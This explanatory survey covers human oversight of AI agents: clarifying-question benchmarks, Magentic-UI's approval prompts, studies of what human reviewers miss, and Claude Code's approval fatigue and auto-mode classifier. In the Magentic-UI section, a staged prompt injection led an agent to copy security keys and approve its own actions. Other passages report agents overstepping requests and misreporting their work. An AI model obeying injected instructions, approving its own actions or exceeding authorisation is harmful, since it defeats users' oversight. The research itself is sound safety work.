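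Newer models also struggled in a harder test. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 software and database tasks for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, each with three to five gaps that the agent could not fill by searching or guessing. A gap might be a missing value, an ambiguous term or a contradiction. The agent could ask questions through a tool, which returned the missing fact if the question matched a gap and otherwise returned a message that the question was irrelevant. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

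| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent must ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The models are probably better at finding gaps than the collapse suggests, because missing a single gap fails the whole task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it found each gap independently, it would find all four gaps in a typical task only about 14% of the time. The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 rarely asked questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found nearly as many database gaps as Claude but wasted almost two-thirds of its questions.

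Before asking a question, an agent can check whether the answer would matter. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that generates programs under different possible answers and uses differences in the programs' behaviour to decide which questions to keep. With agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it balanced missed and needless questions better than the alternatives tested. One alternative left the decision to the model, which often missed necessary questions. Counting questions is a poor measure of this skill, since *CLEAT* (2026) found that methods with similar asking rates can differ substantially in how well they judge when to ask.

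### What to ask, and when

The Claude Sonnet models in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study searched the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. They averaged about four questions per issue, compared with six for Qwen 3 Coder, and Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much information as Qwen did. DeepSeek-V2 asked questions immediately, often about implementation details that a user might not know.

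Agents tend to overlook gaps in the details of a request. In *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026), coding agents covered the intent and scope of a request most reliably. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, covered only about 42% of the expected points on code structure and on the meaning of data. The accounting transfer's reliance on the old date format is an example of such a gap.

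The value of an answer also falls as work proceeds. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,\bigl(1 - C(t)\bigr)$$

Here $V(t)$ is the value of the missing information at time $t$, and $C(t)$ is the share of actions so far that depended on it. To measure the decline, the researchers removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the expected run. The agents could not ask for the information, so the results did not depend on whether they noticed that it was missing.

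On one set of short tool-use tasks, agents that never learned a missing fact about the goal succeeded at least once in three tries 40% of the time. Learning it 10% of the way through raised this success rate to 78%, almost as high as having it from the start. Learning it 30% of the way through raised the rate to only 50%, and by 70% of the way through there was no benefit. Facts about inputs, such as which data source to use, lost their value more slowly. In the paper's code-repair results, learning about a constraint 90% of the way through still raised success from 56% to 68%, which contradicts the abstract's claim that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Some of the groups were very small.

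In a separate test with 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. By the time either model asked about a goal, the answer had lost most of its value.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that asked all their questions before coding with agents that could ask throughout. The 100 tasks came from jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An AI client held the full requirements and answered questions, and a second AI checked its replies for accuracy. GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, completed 49% of the tasks when it had to finish its questions before writing code, but only 26% when it could alternate between the two. For GLM-5.3 Flash,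 another cheap model, the figures were 39% and 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents confused outdated assumptions with current requirements. If so, the problem is how these models handle new information, and stronger models might do better.

Two results together support having an agent inspect the available data first, then ask questions, and only then build. In one test by Trinh and colleagues, the share of gaps that Claude Opus 4.6 found fell from 61% to 11% when it could ask questions but could not inspect the database. Li and colleagues' agents could inspect the files before they finished asking.

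How the user answers also matters. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, simulated three types of user in 341 software projects. Conversations with expert users were short and efficient, while those with vague users were longer and yielded little. Some users changed their requirements late, so a single round of early questions would have missed those changes. Models that asked more effectively did not necessarily write better requirements, which suggests that combining the answers is a separate skill.

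### Training for the whole conversation

Language models may be reluctant to ask because of how developers train them. Common methods reward each reply by itself, and a complete-looking answer scores better than a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation instead. For a reply $m$, the conversation so far $h$ and the user's goal $g$, the reward is

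$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\bigl[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\bigr]$$

where $f$ is a possible continuation. During training, another model plays the user for the next few turns to produce these continuations. $R^*$ combines success at the task with a rating of how engaging the conversation is, and subtracts a penalty for length. A question earns nothing immediately but can earn a high reward if the answer leads to a better result.

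The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and compared it with the original and with a version instructed to ask questions. In simulated coding conversations, the trained model's code passed 13% of the time, compared with 11% for the instructed version and 9.3% for the original. The relative gain is respectable, but all three failed more than 85% of the time.

More useful evidence comes from a study in which 201 online workers each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. They spent 15.6% less time than with the instructed version, which implies that telling the original model to ask questions made the work take about 6% longer. One participant complained that the instructed version "asked me the same questions over and over".

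Training also led the model to ask more needless questions. On a separate set of questions about short texts, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model, and in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%. This change is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does much more harm than an extra question.

Trinh and colleagues use a score that penalises needless questions. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of questions that match a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps found. An agent that uses 50 questions to find four gaps out of five has 80% recall but 8% precision, and scores 14.5%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with a reward based on this score asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database work.

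### When the person is working too

When a person can also edit the work, questions are only one part of collaboration. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared workspace where a person and an agent can both act and send messages at any time. In 150 sessions, 99 people used an agent based on GPT-4o to plan trips, analyse tables or write the related-work section of a research paper. The participants then compared the result with that of a fully autonomous agent given the same initial request.

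The collaborative result won 86% of the comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work. These rates reflect the value of the collaboration more than that of the agent's questions. Participants edited the workspace directly in 21% to 32% of their actions, and people may prefer a result they helped to make. The autonomous agent also had no way to learn preferences that were missing from the initial request.

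Communication failed at some point in 65% of the sessions. For example, agents worked without telling the user what they were doing, or gave poor summaries afterwards. In 40% of sessions, agents lost track of the situation, for instance by repeating a question the user had already answered. People usually worked around these problems, and every session produced a finished result. Simulated users were less successful. With a limit of 30 steps, a collaborative agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished 68% of its travel plans, compared with 99% for the autonomous version. Adding a step in which the agent first decided whether to act, send a message or wait raised the collaborative agent's completion rate to 94%.

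In technical support, the agent often has the solution, but only the customer can carry it out. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with 114 phone problems. The agent could change the customer's account, while a simulated customer controlled the phone's settings, such as airplane mode. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the problems, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%.

When the agent controlled the phone itself, success was 18 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini. This gap somewhat overstates the effect of having to communicate, because the agent that controlled the phone also received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as solving it. The simulated customer made a critical error in 6% of the conversations the researchers checked. All the models date from the first half of 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current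 agents. The comparison still helps separate an agent's ability to solve a problem from its ability to guide someone else through the solution.

### Offering help that nobody requested

An agent that offers help unprompted has all three of LookOut's options, including doing nothing. Suppose it notices that a developer's new function has no tests. Writing them would save the developer 10 minutes if they are wanted and cost 8 minutes to review and delete if they are not. Asking first takes 1 minute. If $p$ is the probability that the developer wants the tests, the expected benefits in minutes are

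$$\text{act: } 10p - 8(1-p) \qquad \text{ask: } 10p - 1 \qquad \text{do nothing: } 0$$

Asking is best when $p$ is between 10% and 87.5%. If the developer is concentrating on something else and loses 3 minutes to the interruption, the range shrinks to between 30% and 62.5%. The agent should stay quiet when $p$ is below the range and write the tests without asking when $p$ is above it. Horvitz points out that unwanted action is also more disruptive when the user is concentrating, which would raise the upper limit again.

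Horvitz also studied when LookOut should offer help. He timed how long users read a message before they scheduled anything, and found that the delay rose with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve. LookOut therefore waited to offer help until the user had probably finished reading. If the user ignored the offer, LookOut withdrew it after a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help. The timing data came from a handful of people using one email program, so the principle of waiting until the user has finished reading is more likely to apply to a coding agent than the curve is.

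Strict turn-taking is not the answer to badly timed messages. In a further test by Shao and colleagues, 20 professional travel planners and data analysts tried their agent with and without enforced turns, and 70% preferred the version in which either side could act or write at any time. One participant still wanted the agent to ask for help when it hit an error. The test measured satisfaction and the quality of the result, but not how long people took to return to their own work after a message.

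### Whether better models will still need to ask

Agents might need to ask fewer questions as models get better at inferring what people want from the code, the earlier conversation and common practice. There is some evidence that models can already do this. Claude Sonnet 4 made up for vague issues by exploring the code at length and trying several solutions, and Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in missing details from its own knowledge. However, Qwen may have succeeded partly because it was familiar with these public projects, in which case its results would be a poor guide to its performance on private ones.

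Some facts are known only to the user. Li and colleagues tested two models under three conditions: with no access to the client, with questions before coding, and with the complete requirements. The table shows the share of tasks the models completed.

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

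Both models could do most of the work once they knew what the client wanted. The low scores without questions overstate how much of the client's intent was impossible to guess, because the tests also required particular input and output formats. Only two cheap models went through all three conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the best models would guess.

When models could ask questions, stronger ones did better, but none came close to completing every task. Among nine models, GPT-6 Astra came first with 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. GPT-6 Astra had helped to write the tasks and tests, which may have favoured it. When given the complete requirements, GPT-5.6 Luna did at least as well, at about a fiftieth of Astra's cost per task. In a typical conversation, the models drew out only between a third and just over half of the hidden requirements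 before they stopped asking.

Neither this benchmark nor HiL-Bench shows how often ordinary requests depend on facts that an agent cannot guess, because the researchers chose or built tasks in which such facts mattered. Better models should need to ask fewer questions overall, because they guess correctly more often, which raises $p$, and may repair a wrong guess faster, which lowers $L$. An agent that sees page links elsewhere on the site can reasonably use them for the list of orders too. But if the site has no other long lists, the agent cannot learn from the code that support staff read page numbers out over the phone.

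## Magentic-UI: shared plans, takeover and action traces

Questions asked at the start cannot cover everything a web agent will run into, such as a ticket price that depends on where the buyer lives. Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, lets a person step in before, during and after a run. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and first tests. In one test task, a family of two adults and children aged five and two wants to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. The agent must calculate how much they would save by buying annual passes instead of day tickets.

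### From the plan to the answer

Magentic-UI is a team of agents directed by a lead agent, the Orchestrator. One agent controls a web browser, another writes and runs code, and a third handles files. The user also counts as a team member, but the Orchestrator is instructed to try the other agents first and to turn to the user when it needs clarification or is stuck.

The Orchestrator first drafts a plan in which each step has a title, details and an agent to carry it out. For the aquarium, the browser agent might look up the prices and the coding agent calculate the difference. The user can rewrite the steps, ask for changes in the chat or accept the plan. This is the easiest time to mention that the family lives in Washington state, because the aquarium has separate prices for residents.

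During the run, the Orchestrator keeps a short record of whether the current step is complete, whether the plan needs to change, and which agent should act next. The user has to approve any changed plan. But a single step can cover many actions, and Mozannar and colleagues often found agents doing more than the step described.

The agent's browser appears inside Magentic-UI's window. The user can pause the run, tick the residency box by hand and then return control to the agent. Users can also take over to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

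Magentic-UI's approval prompts depend on whether the user could undo an action. Developers label each type of action in advance, so that scrolling never needs permission and uploading a file always does. For uncertain cases, such as clicking a button, a separate language model decides whether to ask. Comparing prices should trigger few prompts, but making a purchase should trigger at least one. When 12 people tried the system, half thought it unnecessary to be prompted before adding something to a shopping cart, although several wanted a prompt before a payment. Four wanted to suggest an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting the action.

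The approval prompts work alongside other safeguards, including isolated software containers that keep the agents away from the user's files and logged-in accounts. None of 24 staged attacks succeeded with all the safeguards on. When they were off, instructions hidden in a web page led the agent to copy private security keys. Such instructions also led it to log in to Magentic-UI's interface and approve its own actions, so approval prompts protect the user only if the agent cannot answer them.

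While the agent works on the aquarium question, the user can start other tasks. A red dot marks any run that needs attention. At the end, the user receives an answer and can ask follow-up questions or open each step to see its actions and screenshots. In a later description of the project, Microsoft says Magentic-UI can run on smaller models and consumer hardware, and the design still includes approval of irreversible actions.

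### Help from a simulated user

Mozannar and colleagues first simulated a person to estimate how much human involvement helps. They used 162 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which can require web browsing, code and file handling. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | None |
| A stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% |
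| GPT-4o with notes on how to solve each task | 51.9% | 10% |

The low rates in the last column understate the help the agent received. The simulated user also gave feedback on plans before the runs began and supplied the final answer whenever the agent failed to produce one. The user with notes supplied the answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29 of the 162. The total gain over the agent working alone was about 35 tasks, so the user's answers may account for much of it. The notes were solutions written by people and often contained the correct answer, which the simulated user had instructions not to reveal.

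Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in at any time, not only when the agent asks. This holds if the person notices the problem, but real users may not, and the simulation didn't test whether they would.

### What people missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people catch Magentic-UI's mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. Participants in the first study, who also gave the opinions about approval prompts above, ran three tasks at once. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors and counted how often the person and the agent together finished with a wrong result.

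| Task | Wrong results | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the cart held two |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetiser recipes |
| Compare aquarium passes with day tickets | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed the price of a child's ticket |

In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and guessed it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington. Only two people spotted this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and one because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three people who noticed wanted to use different figures (the average, the highest or the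 weekend price). The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had specified something else, so a stricter count would probably have found more errors.

Some participants noticed a problem but did not act on it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Magentic-UI's slowness made checking harder. On a separate set of web tasks, it took a median of about two minutes when it succeeded and four when it failed. Eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave it running while they did something else. One said that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose" of having an agent. But people who leave may not see the agent skip the residency box. When they return, they have to reconstruct what happened from a long record of text and screenshots, and they may have forgotten what they meant to check.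 Two participants suggested a short summary of each task's status. Four wanted to go back to a faulty step, change it and continue from there.

### Steps, requirements and assumptions

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, but a shorter one can easily omit the detail that would reveal an error. For example, "Read the ticket prices" accurately summarizes a step but doesn't show that the agent left the residency box unticked.

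Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A citation summary briefly explained the answer, with links to the supporting screenshots. A specification listed requirements and assumptions instead of steps. Requirements are conditions the answer must meet, which the user or the agent can write down before the run. Assumptions are choices the agent makes during the run that affect the answer and are hard to list in advance.

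The next table applies this to the aquarium, with invented prices. The agent reports that passes costing $330 would save the family $110. It counted four visits, with tickets at $40 for each adult and $30 for the five-year-old, and free entry for the two-year-old. The last column corrects the mistakes one after another.

| What the agent did | In a list of steps | In a specification | Corrected result |
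|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed the child's price, which is really $25 | "Calculated the total" | Requirement not confirmed: price for a five-year-old | Passes save $90 |
| Missed a residents' discount of $10 a ticket | "Read the ticket prices" | Assumption: the family lives outside Washington | Passes cost $30 more |
| Ignored two visits on days when tickets cost $5 less | "Read the ticket prices" | Assumption: prices are the same every day | Passes cost $60 more |

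Every entry in the list of steps is true, yet the family would lose money by following the agent's advice. The specification also lacks the right prices, but it gives the user something specific to disagree with.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. Each design came with two wrong answers and one right one, and the full trace was always available.

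| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

These differences are weak evidence. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 verdicts out of 23. Each design also had its own tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. The times also include the time participants spent thinking aloud.

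Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, and one wrote that they would have followed a similar process themselves. A sensible process is some evidence that the agent understood the task, but little evidence that each step worked. The flowchart emphasised the process, which usually looks sensible, over its execution. Other participants trusted an answer because it came with evidence, without checking whether the evidence was complete.

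The specification left out the order of events, and some people felt lost without it. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. On average, they liked the full trace least of the four displays but ranked it best for checking an answer.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the full trace with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each item linked to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a completed requirement, a yellow question mark marked an unknown one, and a red cross marked one that the evidence contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The runs came from GPT-5, and the researchers prepared the annotations by hand.

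They reported the results as Hedges' $g$, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread, and $J$ is a correction for small samples that is slightly below 1. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds and $J$ about 0.97, which gives

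$$g = 0.97 \cdot \frac{229.6 - 270.8}{61.7} \approx -0.65$$

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, whatever the sign.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when participants found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | -0.65 | -1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | -0.52 to 0.94 |
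| Confidence when participants missed the error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The confidence interval is roughly the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for time includes zero, so the speed-up could be due to chance, and across all answers the effect on time was only -0.29. For accuracy, the interval runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and for the rise in confidence it only just excludes zero. The calculations for time and confidence also treat several judgments by the same person as independent, which may make the estimates look more precise than they are.

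The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The entire difference in accuracy came from two right answers that people rejected when using the ordinary trace. The new interface therefore showed no sign of helping people catch more errors, and those who missed an error felt more confident with it.

The green ticks may have contributed, because they were based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the list showed a tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A list of requirements would be a stronger safeguard if the ticks were based on something other than the agent's own record.

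A later system, HANSEL, lets users test the evidence directly. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first examined 96 runs by web agents and found that a reader needed only about three of the 12 steps in an average run to check the answer. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the relevant pages and reopens them live, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. If the agent looked for flats in the wrong city, the user can change the city on that page and see the correct results.

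Fourteen people tried HANSEL and a baseline that showed the answer, its source links and the ordinary trace. When they reached the correct answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 with the baseline, a statistically significant difference. Accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% with the baseline, but that difference was not statistically significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants corrected it 68% of the time with HANSEL and 61% with the baseline. Average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7, and some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions. Speed is the best-supported benefit in both studies and helps people who have to check many runs, but neither study shows that faster checks are more accurate.

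### Whether working on the plan helps

If people miss so much afterwards, they might do better to prevent mistakes earlier. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online participants and an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chat model. The agent carried out six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and paying a credit card bill. Its initial plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, check and correct each action, do both, or do neither.

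| What participants could do | Average plan quality, out of 5 | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.8 | 54% |
| Correct actions | 3.8 | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| Both | 3.7 | 56% |

The overall differences in task completion were not significant, partly because editing the plan helped with some tasks and hurt others. The plan for a currency exchange put two transactions into one step, although the agent could take only one action per step. This task always failed when participants could not edit the plan, and succeeded 10% to 13% of the time when they could. The plan for setting alarms was already correct, and editing reduced success from 89–95% to 75–82%. Correcting the agent's actions helped most with planning a trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Success was 22% to 23% when participants could make these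 corrections and 3% to 6% when they could not.

Involving people didn't help them judge when to trust the agent. He et al. counted trust in a plan as well placed if the participant trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust was well placed about half the time in every group, but only 3% to 27% of the time for flawed plans, depending on the task and the group, so most participants trusted plans that contained mistakes. Trust in the results was no better placed when people took part in the execution. Involvement also took more mental effort and lowered people's confidence.

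The agent failed in 235 of the 717 cases where it started with a flawless plan, mostly because it filled in the details of an action incorrectly or could not produce a valid action at all. Current agents should make fewer such errors, but these failures show why approving a plan is a poor substitute for checking how the agent carried it out.

More recent studies suggest that many people do little with a plan once they have it. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta et al., 2026), 24 people used a spreadsheet agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without a planning stage. Planning raised the average time from 8.8 to 10.4 minutes and reduced the rounds of revision from 2.2 to 1.4, but the finished spreadsheets were similar. Only ten participants changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly, although 14 said they liked being able to. Participants answered 88 of the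 agent's 99 clarifying questions, so much of the benefit probably came from the questions.

Software developers have similar habits. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who use coding agents. Six skimmed or hurried through plans, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them 30 minutes.

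Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, which shows developers a plan's assumptions, lets them challenge each one, and lets them add criteria that the finished work must meet. In a comparison with the planning modes of Claude Code and Codex, 16 developers using Waypoint directed more of their changes at what the software should do and how to verify it. They reported more control over the intended work, but their reviews took longer.

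A plan like this for the aquarium could list the family's home state as an assumption if the agent already knew that the state affected the price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that many assumptions arise at decision points that nobody can predict during planning. Asking about every one would burden the user, so the agent should also show which choices it made without asking.

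## Claude Code: approval prompts, interruptions and automatic approval

Magentic-UI mostly asks for approval before actions that would be hard to undo. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked before every file edit and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system, such as one that runs tests or deletes a folder). Developers have used Claude Code long enough for Anthropic's usage records to show how oversight changes over months, which short experiments cannot show.

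### Why approval prompts wear out

Suppose a day's work with the agent produces 200 prompts, and the developer spends 8 seconds on each. Both numbers are invented.

$$200 \times 8 \text{ seconds} = 1{,}600 \text{ seconds} \approx 27 \text{ minutes}$$

This comes to 2.2 hours over a five-day week, or about 11% of the 20 hours a week that Anthropic says the average user spends in Claude Code.

Users spend most of that time on prompts they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of prompts, which leaves 14 refusals among the 200. That is almost two minutes of reading per refusal. The time would be well spent if one refusal saved a customer database, but people do not keep reading each prompt for 8 seconds. The post describes approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

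By August the approval rate had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were sensible. In an experiment described in the same announcement, a research vendor tested whether people would refuse a request that a careful reviewer should reject. The vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on code in a test environment, and at some point replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

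The testers weren't risking their own code, so developers working on a live system would probably do better than 13.6%. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline, because they were equally low throughout. The decline may still overstate fatigue a little, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. The gap could also arise without any difference in attention. If a plan covers 16 actions and the user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, the chance of at least one objection is

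$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 39\%$$

On either reading, a plan replaces many small decisions with one, which is easier for the user. But the user can still decide badly, as many participants in He and colleagues' experiment did when they trusted flawed plans.

Many users turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. Without an automatic check, Claude Code's actions for these users would often go unchecked.

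### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the agent still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

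Between late September and early January, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, without jumping at each new model release, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. It then fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout.

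Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their cause. The table shows common reasons, and their percentages do not add up to 100%.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
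| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request a password or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of the interruptions clearly supplied context or corrected the agent. Many of the others came from people who were tired of waiting or already had what they needed. The researchers could not check by hand how Claude had classified the interruptions, because privacy rules kept them from reading the sessions.

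On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. The researchers see this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, though they warn that it may ask needlessly or at the wrong moment. Under Horvitz's rule, the answer to a question should be worth the interruption, but counting questions doesn't measure this.

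### Whether experienced users are watching

Anthropic argues that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent, from approving each step to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, because people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

The study raises two other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The product also steered new users towards approving each action, so part of the change may come from people turning off a default they disliked. A third possibility is that turning off prompts changes how corrections are counted. A user who sees a bad command in a prompt can refuse it, but without prompts, the same correction counts as an interruption. The interruption rate could therefore rise even if users were no more watchful than before.

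The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Some of the difference between experienced and new users may therefore reflect how heavily they use the tool, rather than how the same people change over time. Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

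The Decoder, a news site, drew a more sceptical conclusion from the same figures: experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The increase in interventions from 5% to 9% is small compared with the doubling of full auto-approval. But neither rate shows how many mistakes users failed to stop, which is the number needed to settle the disagreement.

A later experiment, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), gives some reason for doubt. The researchers randomly assigned Claude Code to favour one option or another, and 50 professional analysts used it to carry out a realistic statistical analysis. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, they cannot have followed the agent merely because its preferences happened to be better. The choices had more than one reasonable answer, so following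 the agent was not necessarily an error. Still, people can be fully engaged in a task and leave its important decisions to the agent.

Close monitoring may also be impossible at the scale some people now work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees did. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Some staff have responded by building tools to keep track of their agents. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for human input accounts for 80% of the delays in the agents' sessions. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the company's study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters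 to the business. An agent's idle time matters little if the person it is waiting for is doing something more valuable.

Anthropic's staff are hardly typical users, but the usage study's conclusion seems too favorable even for ordinary users. The figures show that experienced users remain willing to step in, but give little indication of how often they notice when they should.

### How automatic approval works

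Auto mode, which Anthropic released as a preview in March 2026, replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a second model that reviews an action before the harness carries it out. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, pass without review. Most edits inside the project folder also pass without review, because the developer can inspect and reverse them later. The classifier reviews most other actions, including most shell commands and anything that reaches outside the project.

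The classifier checks what the action would do and whether the user asked for it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a project. The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user asked the agent to cancel a job, and it picked the job whose name matched most closely, which could have belonged to someone else. Each action fits a plausible reading of the request, but the user had not authorised either, so the classifier should block them.

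The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's commentary or stated reasons for acting. Anthropic left these out so that the agent could not sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and found that the classifier caught overreach better without them.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. A mistaken block therefore usually means one more attempt, and the developer may never need to step in. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval.

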